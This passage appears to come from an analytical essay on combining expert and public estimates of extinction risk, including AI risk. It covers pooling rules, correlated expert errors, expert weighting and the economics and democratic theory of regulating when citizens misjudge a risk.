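A rough way to turn this into a variance is to treat the two formats as a random sample of all the ways to ask the question. The sample variance of two numbers is half the square of their difference, so τ² for the AI question would be about 89, which corresponds to a typical error of 9.4 units, or a factor of about 12,000.

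Random error is tiny by comparison. If individual answers had a standard deviation of 4 units, σ² for the average of 912 answers would be 16/912, or about 0.02. Surveying 91,200 people would reduce it to 0.0002, but the total would still be about 89.

Repeating the survey wouldn't help much. Villner and Bottai describe a model by Welton and colleagues in which each flawed study has its own bias, scattered around an average that nobody knows exactly. Adding more studies evens out the scatter but doesn't reduce the uncertainty about the average bias. Ten more surveys that asked for percentages would all share any bias caused by asking for percentages.

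Two formats are a very small sample, and probably few respondents meant "1 in 30 million" literally. Someone who rejects those answers as meaningless would choose a much smaller τ² for the percentages, though it is hard to say how much smaller.

The public's weight also depends on how uncertain the experts' bias is. If the experts' total variance is 4, which means a typical error of about a factor of seven, the public would get about 4% of the weight in a combined estimate. But if the "1 in X" format lowered the experts' estimates by a factor of 1,000, the same rough calculation would give the experts a τ² of 24, and the public's weight would rise to about 21%.

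A government would learn more from testing answer formats on events with known frequencies than from surveying more people, because the tests could measure how much each format biases estimates. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, also suggest training forecasters in simulated worlds, where they could practise judging probabilities below 1%.

### Eighty experts can count as three

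Experts who learn from the same books and colleagues share errors too. If each judge's error has variance s² and any two judges' errors have a correlation of ρ, the average of n judges has an error variance of

s² × (1 + (n − 1)ρ)/n

A group of n judges whose errors have pairwise correlation ρ does as well as n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent judges. Kahn (2012), in *A Generative Bayesian Model for Aggregating Experts' Probabilities*, derives the same expression for experts whose forecasts are in log-odds and notes that it cannot exceed 1/ρ.

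| Correlation between errors | 10 judges count as | 80 judges count as | 912 judges count as |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 80 | 912 |
| 0.1 | 5.3 | 9.0 | 9.9 |
| 0.3 | 2.7 | 3.2 | 3.3 |
| 0.9 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.1 |

With a correlation of 0.3, the tournament's 80 experts would count as about three independent ones. In *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, Clemen and Winkler (1985) similarly described the upper limits on what dependent sources can provide as "remarkably low".

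A shared bias of unknown size is one cause of such correlation. With the figures above for the public, the correlation would be 89/(89 + 16), or 0.85, and the 912 graduates would provide only about as much information as 1.2 independent respondents.

Nobody has measured the correlation for extinction forecasts, so 0.3 is only an illustration. Some evidence suggests it could be lower. *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting* (Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi, 2020) cites research on older expert panels in which very few experts had strongly correlated errors. But those experts were answering answerable questions about their own fields. Extinction forecasts depend more on a few general arguments, so shared errors seem more likely.

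If the correlation between experts' errors is near 0.3, adding judges who make different errors helps more than adding experts. Doubling the panel from 80 to 160 experts would raise its value from 3.24 independent judges to 3.29. Adding one outsider to the original 80 would raise it to 4.24, if the outsider was as accurate as a single expert and made errors uncorrelated with theirs. Even if the outsider's errors had four times the variance, the gain would be more than five times that from the 80 extra experts.

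### Averages and medians

A pooling rule turns several probabilities into one. The arithmetic mean is their sum divided by how many there are. The geometric mean of odds averages their log-odds and converts the result back into a probability. The median is the middle probability when they are sorted by size.

*Average probabilities, not log odds* makes the best case for the arithmetic mean. It argues that if one expert has taken all the evidence into account and the others have nothing to add, but nobody can tell which expert that is, the right probability is the average of all their estimates. It also argues that the geometric mean of odds gives inconsistent answers. In its example, three experts agree that exactly one of three events will happen, and each gives a different event 50% and the other two 25%. The geometric mean of odds gives each event 32.5%, which adds up to 97.5%. A government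 that used this method for each cause of extinction separately would get results that did not match its pooled figure for the total.

The geometric mean of odds suits cases where everyone is estimating the same quantity and their errors are equally likely to raise or lower the log-odds. Kahn mentions that it also has the advantage that, if the experts all learn something new and agree on how strong the evidence is, updating their estimates before pooling gives the same answer as updating the pooled estimate afterwards. The arithmetic mean lacks this property.

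Using the median assumes only that the middle of the group is about right. A few wild answers have little effect on it, because it doesn't depend on how extreme they are. But when the group splits into two camps, a small change in the answers can move the median a lot.

On questions with known outcomes, the geometric rule has usually done a little better than the arithmetic mean. In 2014, Satopää and colleagues tested several rules on 69 geopolitical questions answered by about 1,300 forecasters, and the geometric mean of odds beat both the arithmetic mean and the median. On 847 questions from the forecasting website Metaculus, the average squared error was 0.130 for the geometric rule, 0.134 for the median and 0.138 for the arithmetic mean. Always answering 50% would have scored 0.25, so the choice of rule made little difference. The Metaculus test covered only probabilities from 1% to 99%,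 so a government can't use it to decide how to handle an answer of 1 in 30 million.

### When an average is too cautious

All three rules give a result between the lowest and highest estimates, but the right answer can lie outside that range. In an example adapted from Kahn, an event has a starting probability of 50%, and two well-calibrated experts study it and arrive at 70% and 80%. If their evidence is completely separate, each estimate supports the other, and the right answer is about 90%. If their errors have a correlation of 0.95, the experts are relying on nearly the same evidence, and the right answer is 76%, close to the simple average.

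*Combining and Extremizing Real-Valued Forecasts* (2015) reports Ranjan and Gneiting's general proof that if several forecasters are well calibrated but give different probabilities, any weighted average of their forecasts is badly calibrated. Statisticians sometimes compensate by extremizing, which means moving the average further from 50%. *Modeling Probability Forecasts via Information Diversity* relates the size of this adjustment to how much the forecasters' information overlaps.

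For extinction, it is uncertain even whether the average should be adjusted up or down. Suppose two experts with entirely separate evidence both estimate the risk at 1%. If they started from 50%, both found strong evidence against extinction, and their combined estimate should be about 1 in 9,800. But if they started from 1 in 13,000, roughly a mammal species' chance of dying out over 78 years, both found strong evidence for extinction, and the combined estimate should be about 57%. Most experts on extinction share much of their evidence, so a government has good reason not to adjust the average.

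### Weighting people by test results

Roger Cooke developed a method called the classical model, which weights experts by how well they do on a test. Analysts write questions about the experts' field, choosing ones whose answers they already know or soon will. For each question, an expert gives a median and a range that should contain the answer 90% of the time. Analysts then score the experts on whether the answers fall inside their ranges about as often as they should, and on how narrow the ranges are. The experts with the best scores get the most weight on the questions that nobody can answer yet. Scientists on the Caribbean island of Montserrat used the method during a long volcanic eruption, and others have used it to forecast how fast ice sheets will melt.

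Cooke and colleagues analysed 49 such studies, with 530 experts and 580 test questions. About three-quarters of the experts failed a standard statistical test of their accuracy. *Expert Elicitation*, which covers 33 of the earlier studies, reports that fewer than a third of the experts passed.

To check whether the weights were useful, Cooke and colleagues set them using about 80% of the test questions and tried them on the rest. The weighted combination scored better than an equally weighted one in 42 of the 49 studies. To check whether good scores were luck, they also shuffled each panel's answers among imaginary experts 1,000 times. The real panel's average accuracy beat 95% of the shuffled panels in 20 studies, compared with the two or three expected if skill made no difference.

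The weights for individuals are less trustworthy. In a study of ice sheets with 20 experts and 16 test questions, seven experts could get all the weight or none, depending on which 13 questions the analysts used to set the weights.

The studies also support asking people for ranges. When 48 experts estimated how many of 11,277 samples of ground beef had tested positive for salmonella, the average of their medians was 533. The correct answer was 200, and combining their full ranges gave a median quite close to it, even when all the experts were weighted equally. Asking for ranges in a survey about extinction would also let people who think nobody knows give a very wide one. Cooke and colleagues advise against sending questionnaires to large numbers of experts and hoping that enough reply, which is roughly how researchers have produced the best-known figures on AI.

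Cooke's method, which weights experts by their accuracy on test questions, can't be applied directly to extinction because the test questions have to come from other subjects, such as AI progress, disease outbreaks or past nuclear crises. But in the tournament, accuracy on short-range questions had almost no correlation with estimates of long-range risk, so weighting by accuracy would probably not have changed the pooled estimate much.

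However, the method would change who counts as an expert. A member of the public who passed the test would get more weight than a professor who failed it. This fits premise 4, that governments should follow the more accurate estimate, better than a rule based on job titles would.

### An example: extinction caused by AI

The median estimates of AI-caused extinction by 2100 were 3% for domain experts, 0.38% for superforecasters and 2% for the public when it answered in percentages. With each group weighted equally, the arithmetic mean is 1.8%. Averaging the log-odds instead (−3.48, −5.57 and −3.89) gives −4.31, which converts back to 1.3%.

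The table gives the results for different public estimates. The 50% row shows the result if the public shared the view of the most worried respondents.

| Public's estimate | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean of odds | Median of the groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left out | 1.7% | 1.1% | 1.7% |
| 2% | 1.8% | 1.3% | 2% |
| 1 in 30 million | 1.1% | 0.016% | 0.38% |
| 50% | 18% | 4.7% | 3% |
| Exactly 0 | 1.1% | 0 | 0.38% |

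If the public answers in percentages, the government's decision to include or exclude the public's estimate changes the combined estimate by only a few tenths of a percentage point. If the public answers "1 in 30 million", including it reduces the geometric mean to about 1 in 6,300.

The arithmetic mean is more sensitive to estimates that are far too high, while the geometric mean of odds is more sensitive to estimates that are far too low. With equal weights, even the lowest possible public estimate would reduce the arithmetic mean only to 1.1%. The geometric mean has no such limit. If the public estimate were 1 in 30 billion instead of 1 in 30 million, the geometric mean would fall by another factor of ten, while the arithmetic mean would stay at 1.1%.

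Readers of *Average probabilities, not log odds* argued about which weakness is worse. One described ten people estimating the chance of winning a lottery. Nine say 1 in 100 million and one says 1 in 10. The arithmetic mean is about 1%, which would make the ticket well worth buying, whereas the geometric mean is about 1 in 20 million. Another reader applied the same ten numbers to the chance of catching a virus that contains a certain genetic sequence. Nine people calculate that a match is very unlikely, but the tenth looks the sequence up and finds it in every known variant of the virus that causes Covid. The geometric mean is still about 1 in 20 million, even though the tenth person's estimate is the only useful one.

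Unequal weights make the geometric rule much less sensitive to the public's answer format. If the experts and the superforecasters each have a variance of 4 and the public has a variance of 89, as above, the public gets about 2% of the weight. Changing the public's answer from 2% to 1 in 30 million then lowers the result only from 1.1% to 0.8%.

The choice of pooling rule also matters within a group. Grilo (2024), in *Dispersion in the extinction risk predictions*, pooled the tournament's individual forecasts of extinction from AI after converting them into yearly risks. The arithmetic mean was 0.12% a year, the median 0.013% and the geometric mean of odds 0.0055%. If those risks stayed constant, they would add up to about 9%, 1% and 0.4% by 2100. A government could therefore get estimates that differ by a factor of 22 from the same forecasts, although the forecasters disagreed with each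 other by far more than that.

### Answers of exactly zero

The logarithm of zero is minus infinity, so a single answer of zero makes the geometric mean of odds zero, even if everyone else says 50%. Seven of the 163 forecasts in Grilo's data on AI are zeros, and six of those seven came from superforecasters.

Grilo left the zeros out because nobody can be infinitely confident that humanity will survive. He thinks these forecasters meant that the risk was astronomically low. But leaving out the zeros removes the most optimistic forecasters and raises the average. The alternative is to replace each zero with a small number. In his experiments, Kahn set a minimum of 1 in 10,000 for each expert's probability.

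The number used to replace the seven zeros affects the result. The geometric rule gives about 0.43% by 2100 without the zeros, about 0.36% with each zero replaced by 1 in 10,000, and about 0.17% with each replaced by 1 in a trillion.

The problem is worse in public surveys. In a 2018 survey of 395 Americans, 20% answered zero for the next 100 years. Replacing those zeros with one in a million instead of 1 in 10,000 would lower the pooled odds by a factor of 2.5. The median avoids the problem as long as fewer than half the answers are zero, and the choice of replacement value barely changes the arithmetic mean. Pollsters could reduce the problem by asking everyone who answers zero whether they mean less than 1 in 1,000, less than one in a million, or truly impossible.

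### When the public adds information

A less accurate source can still improve a combined estimate. Once researchers have removed any known bias, the public's estimate deserves some weight if its errors are not too closely correlated with the experts' errors. The correlation must be lower than the experts' typical error divided by the public's, so if the public's errors are typically three times as large, it must be below one third. Researchers could run a first test of this on the tournament's 38 answered questions, though only for short-range forecasts.

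Public estimates are least likely to add independent information when people have taken their numbers from experts. After Hubinger's 10% estimate appeared in the headlines, a survey respondent who answered 10% may have been repeating it. Counting a repeated estimate as a separate one would give Hubinger's opinion extra weight. Pollsters can reduce this problem by asking people which estimates they have heard, or by surveying them before a well-known expert publishes one.

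The public may also know things that experts have to guess. Someone estimating whether an engineered pandemic could end civilisation needs to know how many people would stay at home, accept a new vaccine or keep going to work at a power station, and virologists have no special knowledge of this. People's predictions of their own behaviour are unreliable, but researchers can compare them with what people did during Covid and correct for the difference. Most of the answers would also be ordinary percentages, which the public is used to giving.

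## Public welfare when citizens are wrong about a risk

Some economists have concluded that citizens' mistaken beliefs about a risk can change what a well-informed government should do. Economists have studied this question using an imaginary town where the experts are plainly right and the public is plainly wrong. Premise 4, that policy should follow the more accurate estimate, looks strongest in that case.

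In *Trouble in Happyville*, Portney (1992) asked readers to imagine directing environmental protection in a town of 1,000 adults. The town has an above-average cancer rate, and every resident suspects that a natural substance in the drinking water is the cause. Ten of the world's best risk assessors, including several who work for an anti-cancer campaign group, have found no sign that the substance causes cancer, even at much higher doses. The director has explained this repeatedly, but the residents distrust all government officials. Each resident would still pay $1,000 a year for a treatment plant.

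Economists generally measure a policy's benefit by what people are willing to pay for it. By that rule, the plant is worth $1,000,000 a year, although it would prevent no cancer. Portney asked whether the right figure was $1,000,000, zero or something in between, and invited readers to send in their answers.

He also asked anyone who chose $1,000,000 whether a court should make a factory's owner pay $1,000,000 a year in damages if the factory had put the substance in the water. Someone who would let the residents waste their own money might hesitate to make the owner pay for the residents' mistake. Laws against an exaggerated danger often resemble the factory case, because people who don't share the fear pay part of the cost.

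### Why a director who thinks the water is safe might clean it

Salanié and Treich (2009) compared two well-meaning directors in *Regulation in Happyville*. The populist maximises the town's welfare according to the residents' beliefs, and the paternalist according to his own. As expected, the populist may build the plant, but the paternalist may build it too, because he has to account for how the residents respond.

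An example with invented numbers shows how this can happen. Suppose frightened residents buy bottled water to drink but still cook and wash with tap water. The $1,000 each would pay for the plant might then be divided as follows.

| What the resident expects from the plant | Value per year | Does the paternalist think it is real? |
|---|---|---|
| No more need for bottled water | $400 | Yes |
| Relief from worry | $150 | Yes |
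| A lower risk of cancer | $450 | No |

If the paternalist does nothing, the residents will spend $400,000 a year on bottled water to avoid a harmless substance, and he can't talk them out of it. If he builds the plant, they will go back to drinking from the tap. A plant that costs $300,000 a year would therefore leave the town $100,000 a year better off, even if he gives no weight to their worry and is certain that the water was already safe.

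If the plant cost $700,000, only the populist would build it. The paternalist would also reject the $300,000 plant if he expected only half the residents to trust it, since it would then save just $200,000 on bottled water. Trust could well be that low in a town where nobody believes officials.

Lavaine, in *Risk of pollution and the cost of misinformation*, found that households in Mexico spent money on bottled water after residual waste plants opened between 2000 and 2011.

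The paternalist wants the plant only for its effect on the residents' beliefs, so a dummy plant costing $20,000 would suit him better, as long as nobody found out. To reject the dummy plant, he would need some other reason, such as a duty to be honest or the damage to public trust if the residents discovered the trick.

### Whether fear counts

Bottled water is an ordinary expense, but economists disagree about whether to count the $150 of worry. Johansson-Stenman (2008) counts it in *Mad cows, terrorism and junk food*. In his model, people's welfare depends on both the objective risk and the risk they perceive. The objective risk determines how many fall ill or die. The perceived risk matters because fear is unpleasant in itself and because people's beliefs affect what they buy and do.

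An earlier version of the paper, *Should policy be concerned with objective or subjective risks?*, explicitly assumes the value judgment behind this, that governments should care about how well people's lives can be expected to go, which sometimes means overriding what they want. On this view, a paternalist in Happyville would value the plant's benefit at $550,000, which is one way to arrive at Portney's "some number in between".

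Viscusi and Gayer (2016), in *Rational Benefit Assessment for an Irrational World*, would count no benefit from the plant. They imagine a government that can clean up one of two waste sites. One is harmless but frightens people, while the other poses a real danger that people judge correctly and fear less. Viscusi and Gayer count only the reduction in actual risk, so they would clean up the dangerous site. They would usually deal with mistaken fears by informing people.

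Their rule has a practical advantage, because if governments pay to relieve fear, anyone who wants public money has a reason to spread fear. But when persuasion has failed, as in Happyville, the rule leaves out losses that even a fully informed observer would recognise. Viscusi and Gayer themselves describe how an exaggerated fear can do physical harm. In a survey Viscusi ran, people thought e-cigarettes were about two-thirds as dangerous as conventional cigarettes, when they are actually far less dangerous than that. Some smokers will therefore keep smoking conventional cigarettes.

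They also argue that passengers' exaggerated fear of flying is no reason for stricter airline safety standards. By Salanié and Treich's reasoning, the fear could be a reason if stricter standards persuaded frightened travellers to fly instead of driving, which is more dangerous.

### When to spend on information instead

Johansson-Stenman derives rules for three kinds of policy: public spending to reduce a risk, taxes that discourage people from harming themselves by mistake (such as a tax on fatty food), and information that costs money to provide. Information is worth paying for if the benefit of removing fear and mistaken choices exceeds its cost. It is better than physical protection if its net benefit is larger.

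Suppose Happyville's plant costs $500,000 a year and an information campaign costs $100,000. The plant would remove the full $550,000 cost of worry and bottled water, for a net gain of $50,000. A campaign that convinced 40% of residents would remove $220,000 of that cost, for a net gain of $120,000. The campaign is the better choice if it convinces more than about 27% of residents. Portney assumes that residents can't be convinced at all, so the plant is the paternalist's only remaining option.

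### A town that is too calm

Premise 2 describes the opposite case, a town where the danger is real and the residents are calm. Suppose the water causes illness that costs each resident an average of $900 a year. Residents could avoid the illness by buying bottled water for $400, but they see no reason to. The populist does nothing, because the residents would pay nothing for a plant. The paternalist compares the cost of a plant with the harm he expects.

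The table shows how much each resident loses without a plant, excluding worry. A paternalist would spend at most that amount per resident to build one.

| Town | Residents know the truth | Residents are mistaken |
|---|---|---|
| Safe water, frightened residents | $0 | $400 |
| Dangerous water, calm residents | $400 | $900 |

In both towns, the residents' mistake makes the plant more valuable, because the frightened residents buy protection they don't need and the calm ones don't buy protection they do need. At $600 per resident, a plant would be a poor choice for a town that knew its water was dangerous, because bottled water is cheaper. It would be a good choice for the calm town, unless the director could warn everyone. If a warning cost $50 per resident and everyone believed it, the warning and bottled water would together cost $450 per resident, less than the plant.

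A related theoretical paper, *Regulating an agent with different beliefs*, gives a more general version of this result. In many situations, the change in the best policy depends on how far the citizens' beliefs are from the regulator's, not on whether the citizens overestimate or underestimate the risk.

However, a larger gap can also call for less government action, and the paper gives the conditions under which it always does. For example, a government might be deciding whether to open a mountain path. People who exaggerate the danger will use the path too little, and people who underrate it will have too many accidents. Either mistake makes the path less valuable, so the government has less reason to open it.

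If this result applied to extinction, it would make premise 2 less important. A regulator who trusted his own estimate would need to know the size of the public's error but could often ignore its direction. But the result depends on citizens making choices that expose them to the risk or protect them from it.

### Extinction leaves little to choose

These economists were mostly writing about water, food and similar risks, so applying their models to extinction is an inference. The main difference is that people can buy bottled water if they think their tap water is unsafe, but they can do almost nothing to protect themselves from extinction. A household that correctly believes an engineered virus could kill everyone is therefore in nearly as much danger as one that has never thought about it.

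Ignorance cost each resident of the calm town $500, because they lost $900 through illness when they could have spent $400 on protection. If no protection had been available, they would have lost $900 whether or not they knew about the danger, so the plant would have been worth $900 per resident either way.

So when the public is calm about extinction, the paternalist's only remaining reason to act is the danger as he estimates it. That may be a very strong reason, but it depends entirely on an estimate that nobody can check. The director of the frightened town could justify a $300,000 plant whether or not he was right about the water, because residents were spending $400,000 on bottled water, a figure anyone could verify from shop receipts.

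The case for informing the public is also different for extinction risk. A warning about contaminated water lets people protect themselves, but a warning about extinction mostly worries them. It could make them worse off if only its effect on their private lives is counted. Its benefits would have to come from other effects, such as voters supporting prevention or scientists choosing safer research. The residents in Portney's example are consumers with a demand for clean water, so the example is of little help in assessing warnings about extinction.

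Relief from worry is a stronger reason to regulate if the public is more afraid than the regulator, as some survey answers given as percentages suggest. A government that thought AI posed no risk of extinction might still regulate it to reassure people. Jain's report on American voters suggests that this benefit would be modest, since far more voters thought extinction from AI was likely than ranked AI among their top issues. A new law might also alarm people by appearing to confirm the danger.

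Even frightened people may take few precautions against a danger they have not experienced directly, and nobody has direct experience of extinction. Viscusi and Zeckhauser (2014) surveyed a large, nationally representative US sample about illness from tap water. People with direct experience of the problem were more likely to drink bottled water, but indirect experience had no such effect.

Private choices matter more in disasters that some people survive. A household with several months of food might do better after a nuclear war, and people who underestimate a new disease may spread it by carrying on as normal. The public's beliefs can therefore affect how dangerous a pandemic is, as well as how exposed people are to it. Even a paternalist who thought those beliefs were wrong would have good reason to find out what they are.

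The choices of the people who create a danger matter even more. A laboratory that underestimates the risk of an experiment will run it too often, just as the calm residents drink too much of the water. The model of an agent with different beliefs therefore seems to fit laboratories and AI companies better than it fits ordinary citizens. But most of the harm would fall on other people, so a government would have reason to restrain a laboratory even if the laboratory estimated the risk correctly.

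### If the director is wrong

These arguments for the paternalist all assume that his belief about the risk is right. Portney made this easy to accept by giving him ten unanimous assessors and a substance they could test. A regulator worried about extinction has no unanimous assessors and no such test. Suppose the director in the calm town might be wrong and the water might be harmless. If a plant costs $600 per resident and would prevent $900 of illness if the water is dangerous, it is worth building only if he is more than two-thirds sure of the danger.

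Officials can also judge the public irrational when their own model is flawed. Viscusi and Gayer give the example of US fuel economy rules for cars and light trucks. The Department of Transportation estimated the benefits at $521 billion, of which $440 billion came from correcting the supposed irrationality of buyers who passed up cars that would have saved them money. Without that part, the benefits were $81 billion, less than the rules' $177 billion cost. Viscusi and Gayer think buyers may have cared about things the analysis left out, such as acceleration.

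They propose that before an agency applies evidence of a bias to a new setting, it should check that the bias exists there and measure its size. Overriding the public on extinction risk would be hard to justify under this test, because most of the evidence of bias comes from familiar causes of death and small gambles.

A mistaken paternalist could also go uncorrected for a long time. *Agencies and Science-Experiment Risk* (2016) doubts that voters can be relied on to correct an agency's mistake about an experiment's danger, because voters share the experts' biases and politicians mostly respond to public pressure.

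Citizens may also know something that the regulator doesn't. *The Subtlety of Optimal Paternalism in a Population with Bounded Rationality* (2024) gives the example of patients who judge their risk of breast cancer partly from personal facts that the treatment guidelines don't use. Happyville's residents have some evidence of their own, because the cancer rate is above average. The assessors have cleared one substance but haven't explained the cancers. A director who treats the residents' fear as only an error might stop looking for the cause.

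The populist has a problem too, because he needs to know what citizens believe. Portney simply stipulates that every resident would pay $1,000. A populist dealing with extinction risk would first have to choose between the public's estimates of 5% and 1 in 15 million, and would also have to decide whose beliefs to follow. Salanié and Treich (2005), in *Designing a public regulation when risk perceptions differ comparing paternalism and populism*, treat disagreement as a fundamental feature of risks and note that perceptions also vary within the public.

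Robinson and Hammitt (2011), in *Behavioral Economics and Regulatory Analysis*, take a position between the two directors. They want analysts to stop labelling people's values rational or irrational and to rely on the preferences people express once they have had information and time to think. This helps little in Happyville, where the residents have heard the evidence and rejected it. It is more promising for extinction, which many people have hardly thought about, although they might still disagree with the experts after doing so.

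A government may eventually have to choose between following the public's preferences and acting on its own view of the facts. Hammitt points out in *Positive versus Normative Justifications* that following people's apparent preferences can mean accepting errors they would want to avoid, while correcting those errors can mean rejecting policies they prefer. He regards this choice as part of a larger question about the proper role of representative government.

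## Errors of fact, values and the right to decide

Citizens of a democracy don't have to pass a test before they vote, but the argument for setting public judgment aside implies that they should have less say on some questions because they are wrong about the facts. The law professor Cass Sunstein and four of his critics debated that implication in the *Harvard Law Review* in 2006.

### Sunstein's case for expert agencies

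Sunstein distinguishes technocrats, who want regulators to follow the science and educate people who have the facts wrong, from populists, who think a democracy should respond to what its citizens fear. Joe Biden, then a senator, took the populist side in 1994 at the Supreme Court nomination hearings for Stephen Breyer, who had written a book defending the technocratic view. Biden said Americans know that coal dust kills more people than nuclear reactors do but still fear the reactors more. He thought it presumptuous to assume that a cost-benefit analysis would change their values.

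The Americans in Biden's example have made no factual mistake, so a technocrat has nothing to correct. Sunstein was more concerned about people who have made one. In his 2005 book *Laws of Fear*, he wrote that "democratic governments should respond to people's values, not to their blunders". In *Misfearing* (2006), he says such blunders include fearing things that pose little danger and neglecting serious risks. He attributes them to bounded rationality, the limits on people's time, information and ability to reason. Premise 2 is that the public neglects extinction in this way.

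His remedy was to give regulatory power to experts whom politicians can't easily pressure, and to have them decide by cost-benefit analysis, using facts from scientists and values from the public. Suppose workers demand an extra $100 a year to accept a 1 in 100,000 chance of dying on the job. Across 100,000 workers, that comes to $10 million for one expected death, so analysts would count the benefit of preventing a death as $10 million. They would then multiply that by the number of deaths scientists expect a rule to prevent, even if the public expects a different number.

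On this account, an agency can respect the public by overruling it. If people would drop a fear after thinking it through, an agency that ignores the fear is doing what they would then want.

Both halves of the analysis are hard to apply to extinction. Scientists have no agreed estimate of its probability, and wages show only how much people must be paid to accept a risk to themselves. When a miner dies at work, his family and country survive him, so his pay does not show how much he would give up for humanity to continue after his death.

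### Beliefs that follow cultural lines

*Fear of Democracy* (2005), a review of Sunstein's *Laws of Fear*, argued that he had left out culture. Dan Kahan, a law professor at Yale, and Paul Slovic, the psychologist who studied dread and unfamiliarity, wrote it with Donald Braman and John Gastil. They described cultural cognition, the tendency to form beliefs about risks that fit one's group and values.

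Two scales from the work of Mary Douglas and Aaron Wildavsky describe people's values. One runs from individualism, which favors solving society's problems through markets and private choice, to communitarianism, which favors solving them collectively. The other runs from hierarchy to egalitarianism and concerns how firmly society should rank people by role and authority. A hierarchical individualist tends to see rules for industry as criticism of business leaders and markets, and therefore to judge industry safe. An egalitarian who sees industry as a source of injustice tends to judge it dangerous.

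The theory explains a pattern that mental shortcuts alone do not. *Democratic Decision Making and the Psychology of Risk* (Christiansen and Hallsson, 2017) cites a US survey in which 79% of liberal Democrats but only 15% of conservative Republicans accepted that human activity is warming the planet. People who deny global warming are also likely to consider nuclear power safe, and scientists tend to agree with them about that. If conservatives simply relied more on shortcuts, we would expect them to disagree with scientists about most risks.

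Kahan and several colleagues tested the idea with a table of results from an invented study of a skin cream. Such tables are hard to read because most users can improve even when the cream seems to do harm. For example, if 200 users improved and 100 got worse, while 100 non-users improved and 20 got worse, then only 67% of users improved, compared with 83% of non-users. Fewer than half the participants read their table correctly. Those who were better with numbers were more likely to read it correctly, whatever their politics.

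Other participants saw the same kind of table, but about crime in cities with and without a new gun-control law. Liberals tended to get the right answer when the table showed that gun control had reduced crime, and conservatives when it showed that crime had gone up. Skill with numbers helped people a lot when the answer suited their side and hardly at all when it didn't.

Some of this could be ordinary caution, since a person who has read good research on gun laws has reason to distrust a surprising table. But the researchers asked what the table showed, and prior knowledge of gun laws shouldn't affect the answer.

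People may also choose their values to fit their fears. A reader raised this possibility in a comment on *The Secret Ambition of Cass Sunstein* (Kahan 2005), a blog post about the dispute. Kahan replied that he could see how egalitarian views would lead someone to think industry dangerous, but not how a fear of nuclear power would make anyone want to distribute wealth more equally. He acknowledged that he was relying mainly on theory, with some support from statistical modelling by the psychologist Ellen Peters.

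The two sides also disagree about emotion. Sunstein treats it as a shortcut that replaces thought. Kahan, in *Two Conceptions of Emotion in Risk Regulation*, follows the philosopher Martha Nussbaum in treating it as a way of perceiving what matters. Grief is the fitting response to the death of someone we value, and a person who can't feel it is missing something. By the same reasoning, someone who feels nothing at the thought of a billion deaths may be failing to notice a value they hold. Kahan thinks education and discussion can improve such responses, so he sees no need to keep them from influencing the law.

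### Whether a cultural belief is still a mistake

Sunstein answered that cultural cognition is largely a product of bounded rationality. For example, social influence affects people's judgments, and taking a belief from those around you is also a mental shortcut. He argued that officials should not neglect people's values, but that ignoring their errors of fact is not undemocratic.

Kahan spent much of the next decade testing whether shortcuts were the cause. He reviews the results in the Cultural Cognition Project's *Is cultural cognition an instance of “bounded rationality”?* In several surveys, the people most inclined to slow, effortful reasoning were also the most divided over climate change, fracking and concealed handguns. If hasty thinking had caused the divisions, careful thinkers should have been less divided.

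Kahan argues that one person's opinion about climate change has no effect on the climate, but she can lose the friends she depends on if her opinion is unpopular with them. It is therefore rational for her to believe what her group believes. When everyone does this, society is slow to recognise real dangers. Kahan calls this a tragedy of the science communications commons, a comparison Wiener also makes.

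This research undermines Sunstein's psychology more than his politics. A brilliant engineer who dislikes the party that wants to close a cracked dam might spend a month building a case that the dam is sound. She has been careful, but the valley will still flood. Sunstein's principle still applies to her, because it requires only that she is wrong. But he can no longer assume that she would agree with the experts if she thought harder, and that assumption was his best answer to anyone who finds it disrespectful to overrule her.

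In *Cultural Evaluations of Risk*, Kahan and Slovic (2006) treated what causes cultural beliefs about risk and whether those beliefs should guide the law as separate questions. They denied that mental shortcuts explain cultural cognition, but said only that the resulting beliefs should "sometimes" guide the law. They conceded that they had overstated their position if they seemed to want a democracy to respect every cultural belief about risk, however badly it fits the evidence.

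Kahan saw a danger in the democratic alternative as well. If people want the government to restrict guns or drugs mainly because they dislike what gun owners or drug users stand for, a government that does so is using the law to favour one way of life over another, which liberal governments are supposed to avoid. The technical language of cost-benefit analysis might reduce conflict by hiding the values in dispute, and Kahan wondered, half seriously, whether this was Sunstein's secret ambition. He was reluctant to defend cost-benefit analysis on those grounds, because doing so assumes that people can't discuss their values openly and still respect each other's.

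### Three democratic ideals

Christiansen and Hallsson of the University of Copenhagen tested both positions against three ideals: policy should respond to citizens' preferences, everyone who lives under a policy should be able to reasonably accept it, and citizens should take part in public deliberation.

It is hard to tell whether a public demand reflects people's values or a factual error. A policy preference, such as support for a ban, combines a belief about how likely the danger is with a judgment of how much it matters. Someone who wants AI research stopped might put the chance of disaster at 20%, or might put it at 0.1% and find even that intolerable, so the demand alone doesn't show that they have made an error.

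Christiansen and Hallsson therefore restate Sunstein's principle as the view that policy should respond to the preferences people would have if their factual beliefs were true. Those preferences are hard to identify. Cost-benefit analysis tries to calculate them by combining scientists' facts with the public's willingness to pay, but Christiansen and Hallsson doubt that it succeeds. It applies prices from the labour market to very different settings, and the biases that distort people's estimates of risk can also distort the prices. In surveys, some people offer nothing or an absurdly large sum because they object to putting a price on what is being valued, and analysts usually discard their answers.

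Governments then face what Christiansen and Hallsson call the responsiveness dilemma. If they follow public demands, they give weight to false beliefs, but if they shield policy from those demands, they neglect people's values.

Christiansen and Hallsson think cultural cognition does little to resolve the problem. Kahan and his colleagues had argued that people would mostly keep their policy preferences even after learning the facts, which would be a reason to follow those preferences as they stand. Christiansen and Hallsson reply that reducing people's bias about the facts does shift their preferences. They also distrust any preference that no fact could change. For example, people who opposed any limit on a factory's emissions even after these proved seriously harmful would seem indifferent to their neighbours' health, while people who still wanted a ban after the emissions proved harmless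 would seem to be using safety as an excuse to attack industry.

The example is persuasive because the emissions raise only one issue. Someone who learned that AI posed no extinction risk could still want to restrict it to protect jobs or limit the power it gives a few companies. A democracy ought to hear those reasons, though it would help if people stated them directly.

Kahan and his colleagues worried that any policy on a disputed risk may lack legitimacy because it endorses some group's worldview. Christiansen and Hallsson answer with a case in which everyone agrees that gun control is justified only if it saves lives, but the evidence leaves open whether it does. The government has to act on one assumption or the other, and each suits one group. If suiting one group made a policy illegitimate, no policy would be legitimate, including doing nothing, so acting on either assumption must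 be acceptable.

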